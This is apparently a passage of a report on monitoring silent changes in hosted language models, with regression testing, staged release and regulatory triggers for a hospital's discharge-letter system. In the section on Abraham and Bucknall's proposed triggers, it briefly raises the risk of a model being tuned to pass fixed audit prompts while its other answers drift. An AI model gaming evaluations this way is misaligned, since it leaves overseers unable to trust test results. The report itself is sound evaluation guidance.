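The best-known evidence of change comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same tasks. On one task, judging whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

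The June version of GPT-4 called almost all the numbers composite. Half of them were prime, so this gives about 50% accuracy whatever the model's ability. The fall in accuracy may therefore not show that the model got worse at identifying primes. Its average answer also shrank from 638 characters to 4, because it had stopped following the instruction to reason step by step. The prompt worked on one version but largely stopped working on the next, which is a good reason to retest the prompt and the model together.

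Chen and colleagues found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%. They compared two dated versions that customers could choose between, so the study is weak evidence of silent change, although people sometimes cite it for that. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), for example, describes the drop as happening without a version change.

Newer studies have checked whether a model changes while its name stays the same. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies offer a model, and asked for one token in reply. They recorded the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so they compared each day's averages with the next day's and flagged only large jumps.

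Over more than four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes arrive at random at that rate, a customer of one endpoint has about a 58% chance of at least one in a year. Fireworks had 2.2 per endpoint per year and OpenAI had none, though 6.9 endpoint-years without a change is too little data to rule out a rate of about 0.4 a year. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host. When the researchers asked four suppliers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those that declined, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

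Most suppliers don't provide log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's replies. It sets the temperature to zero and looks for short inputs for which the two most likely tokens are almost tied, so that the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model is usually enough to break the tie, after which it always gives the same token. If a two-way tie is still intact, three replies to the same input will match by chance a quarter of the time. With five such inputs, the three replies will match for every input in only about one in a thousand checks.

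In 23 days of monitoring, 8 of 53 endpoints changed persistently. Together AI, a hosting company, confirmed one of the changes in its changelog. It had redirected requests for a model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. Nobody outside the suppliers knows what changed at the other seven endpoints.

Neither study shows that the outputs became worse, and a change in either the hardware or the model can set off such a detector. But hourly checks cost less than a dollar a year per endpoint at the prices in the studies, so the hospital could run them and follow each alarm with a regression test. It should also have the system redraft twenty fixed cases every night and have a program compare the medicines and doses, because a check of one output token can't reveal a fault in the pharmacy link.

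A model's behaviour can change a great deal while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested how chatbots respond to users with delusional ideas. In August 2025 results, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October, through the same programming interface, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar factor, while GPT-4o had hardly changed. The August results came from another group, which ran the benchmark first, so differences in how the two groups ran it may explain some of the reversal. GPT-4o's stable results make it less likely that these differences explain all of it.

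### A regression test on a new version

Suppose the supplier announces a new version of the hospital's model. The hospital reruns the 600 test cases, and two doctors grade each draft as acceptable or faulty. The old version produced 48 faulty drafts. The new version produces faulty drafts in 12 cases where the old draft was acceptable, and acceptable drafts in 6 cases where the old draft was faulty, for a total of 54 faulty drafts.

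The doctors should grade old and new drafts together without knowing which is which, so that nobody mistakes stricter grading for a worse model.

The other 582 cases came out the same way on both versions, so they don't help to show which is better. The exact paired test uses only the 18 that changed. If the versions were equally good, each of those cases would be as likely to get worse as to get better, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6, in either direction, is

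p = 2 × P(12 or more heads in 18 tosses) = 2 × 31,180 / 262,144 ≈ 0.24.

A difference this large would appear about a quarter of the time even if quality had not changed. With 18 changed cases, the split would have to be at least 14 to 4 for p to fall below 0.05.

A high p-value doesn't show that the new version is as good. If its true rate of faulty drafts were one percentage point higher and 3% of cases changed, as here, the hospital would need about 2,350 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

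Some of the 18 cases may have changed only because the system words each draft differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that in the 2023 study of ChatGPT, the same version gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again. At 2.8%, about 17 of the hospital's 600 cases would change between two runs of the old version. The study used test questions, and the rate may be different for discharge summaries, so the hospital should measure its own rate by running the old version twice.

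Whatever the p-value, doctors must still read the 12 new failures. The statistical test counts a misspelt ward name and a dose ten times too high as one failure each, and it can't show whether failures have a common cause. Suppose three of the 12 drafts omit the date of the next blood test, and all three patients take warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose depends on that test. The hospital may then have found a fault that affects every patient on warfarin, even though the overall result looked like chance.

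To find out whether a failure is systematic, the hospital can run each of the 12 cases five more times on both versions. A doctor checking only for the known fault can read the 120 drafts in two hours, at one minute each. If the new version omits the blood test in all five drafts of a case and the old version in none, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The hospital then has to decide whether to adopt the new version. *Test Before You Deploy* recommends compatibility gates, which automatically block an update that fails a defined standard until someone reviews it. The hospital's gate could require at most 6 serious errors in 600, as before, and no unexplained failure that could harm a patient. But a gate is useful only while the old version is available. If the supplier replaces the model behind an alias, the patients' letters change before the test begins. The hospital should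 therefore pin a version wherever it can and negotiate enough notice of its withdrawal to run the test twice. The first run may lead to a new prompt, which would also need testing.

The hospital should also make sure that it is allowed to test the system. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking in their terms, or prohibit competitive use in language broad enough to discourage it. A hospital that checks its own letters isn't competing with anyone, but it's better for the contract to permit the testing explicitly.

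### Opening the new clinic in stages

A regression test on the old cases can't cover the transplant clinic. After trying the system on borrowed records, the hospital needs a limited release in which a transplant specialist checks every draft against the patient's record before the draft leaves the clinic.

The hospital must decide beforehand how many cases are enough to relax this rule. To rule out a 2% rate of serious errors with 95% confidence, as in its original test, it needs 149 drafts with no serious errors, 236 with at most one, or 313 with at most two. The clinic produces about 38 drafts a week, so collecting them would take roughly four, six or eight weeks, respectively.

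The hospital does better to choose one sample size in advance than to check the results after four weeks and extend the trial if there has been an error. Extending it this way gives a system with a true error rate of 2% three chances to pass, which raises its total chance of passing from 5% to about 9%. If the hospital chooses a sample size of 313, a single early error won't make the system fail.

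The first eight weeks may not be typical. A new clinic may start by treating infections in patients who had their transplants elsewhere, and perform its own transplants only later. The hospital should list the kinds of patient it expects and keep full review for any kind it has hardly seen.

If the system passes, the hospital can set a confidence threshold for the clinic and let drafts above it go to the ward doctor for the usual check. A system's accuracy alone doesn't determine how much review it needs. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agents on 750 clinical audit cases, such as determining whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were 72.8% and 72.5% accurate on their own, but to reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet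 5's.

Chatrath and colleagues choose the cheapest review policy that meets their target on one set of cases, then test it unchanged on cases they held back. The hospital can follow the same steps, though their 76% target would be far too low for its letters. It could set the threshold using the clinic's first 200 graded drafts and test it on the next few hundred.

Some checks should stay in place no matter how well the trial goes, because 313 drafts are too few to rule out rare dose errors. For example, a program that compares every dose with the pharmacy record costs little to keep running.

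Staged release also suits new versions. Anthropic normally releases changes to small "canary" groups of users before everyone else. After the faults of April 2026, it promised longer trial periods and more gradual releases for changes that might reduce quality. The hospital could give a new version to two wards for a fortnight, which would limit the harm from an obvious fault, though two wards would produce too few letters to reveal a rare one.

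### What the rules require

Rules on re-evaluation have to define which changes require it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new submission when a change to a medical device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, US law has let manufacturers make planned changes without a new submission if they follow a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has authorised. Under the FDA's final guidance of December 2024 on AI-enabled devices, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

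A tool that only drafts letters for a doctor may not count as a medical device, but the hospital could use the same format. For example, it might agree beforehand that a new model version can go live if it makes at most 6 serious errors in a regression test of 600 drafts. The format suits changes that the hospital controls, but it is less useful for a supplier's unannounced change, because the hospital cannot describe that change in advance.

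The European Union's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk system. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. Under the original text, these obligations applied to the listed high-risk uses from August 2026. Certavixx Technologies states that the EU has since deferred its high-risk obligations to the end of 2027.

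Under this definition, the legal trigger for re-evaluation can differ from the statistical one. The hospital's stated purpose for the system is to draft summaries for adult inpatients, who include transplant patients. Opening the clinic would therefore arguably not modify the system at all, even if the system were high-risk, yet the hospital has no evidence about how it performs there.

Suppliers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, and the EU's voluntary code of practice of July 2025 explains how to meet them. For the models with the greatest potential for large-scale harm, the code asks companies to update their risk reports when something materially undermines the earlier case for release, such as further training, new tools or a serious incident. Like the hospital, the code combines these triggers with a schedule, asking each company to update the reports on its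 most capable models every six months, with exceptions.

Abraham and Bucknall object that words such as "material" and "substantial" seldom come with a measurable threshold of behaviour. They propose three triggers:

| What happens | What the supplier must do |
|---|---|
| A large shift in capability or refusals, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the model again in full |
| Measurable drift in answers to a fixed set of prompts | Update the documentation |
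| A change to instructions, filters, retrieval, routing or tools | Log and disclose the change within a fixed time |

This would help the hospital most with changes to components, since the hospital needs only a dated notice to start a regression test. The thresholds for the other two still have to be chosen. A supplier could also tune its model to the fixed prompts while its answers to other prompts drift. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the prompts or secretly giving some to outside testers, which they expect to reduce the problem but not remove it.

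Developers' own frameworks have used both general wording and numerical thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers new frontier models and significant changes in how the company deploys an existing one, if those changes make earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements. Companies revise these frameworks often, so these versions may no longer be in force. Their purpose is also narrower than the hospital's, because they are meant to catch models that have become dangerously capable, for example at helping to make weapons. A model that had become slightly worse at copying doses would not trigger them.

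### How one company approves a model change

GitLab, which makes a platform for software developers, describes in its company handbook how it approves AI models. A product team that wants a new model explains what the model is for, which criteria matter most and when the team needs an answer. A central team then tests the model's speed, computing needs and ability to handle more users. The product team supplies the test data for its feature and remains responsible for that feature's quality.

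GitLab aims to finish its report on a candidate model in five working days for an existing vendor and fifteen for a new one. It tracks these targets only for open-source models because it can't control how quickly other vendors respond. The report compares the candidate's speed and quality with those of the model in use, including the correctness of chat answers and the accuracy of suggested code. It also places the candidate's cost in one of three bands, the highest being more than five times the present cost, and records whether the legal team has approved the model.

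GitLab has a five-day process for urgent cases, limited to open-source models. Staff spend the first two days running a basic check with a fixed set of prompts and reviewing the vendor's terms, the next two running fuller tests, and the last on a review that ends in a decision to go ahead or stop. The product team accepts the risk that the lawyers will reject a model that passes every test.

The hospital could adopt GitLab's deadlines, division of work and recorded decision. It would have to add a numerical pass mark and a rule for changes that a supplier makes without notice, which GitLab's procedure lacks. GitLab uses its fast process mainly when a promising new model appears or a team faces a critical deadline, whereas the hospital would need a fast process when a supplier withdraws the old model at short notice and the wards still have about 1,900 letters a week to send.
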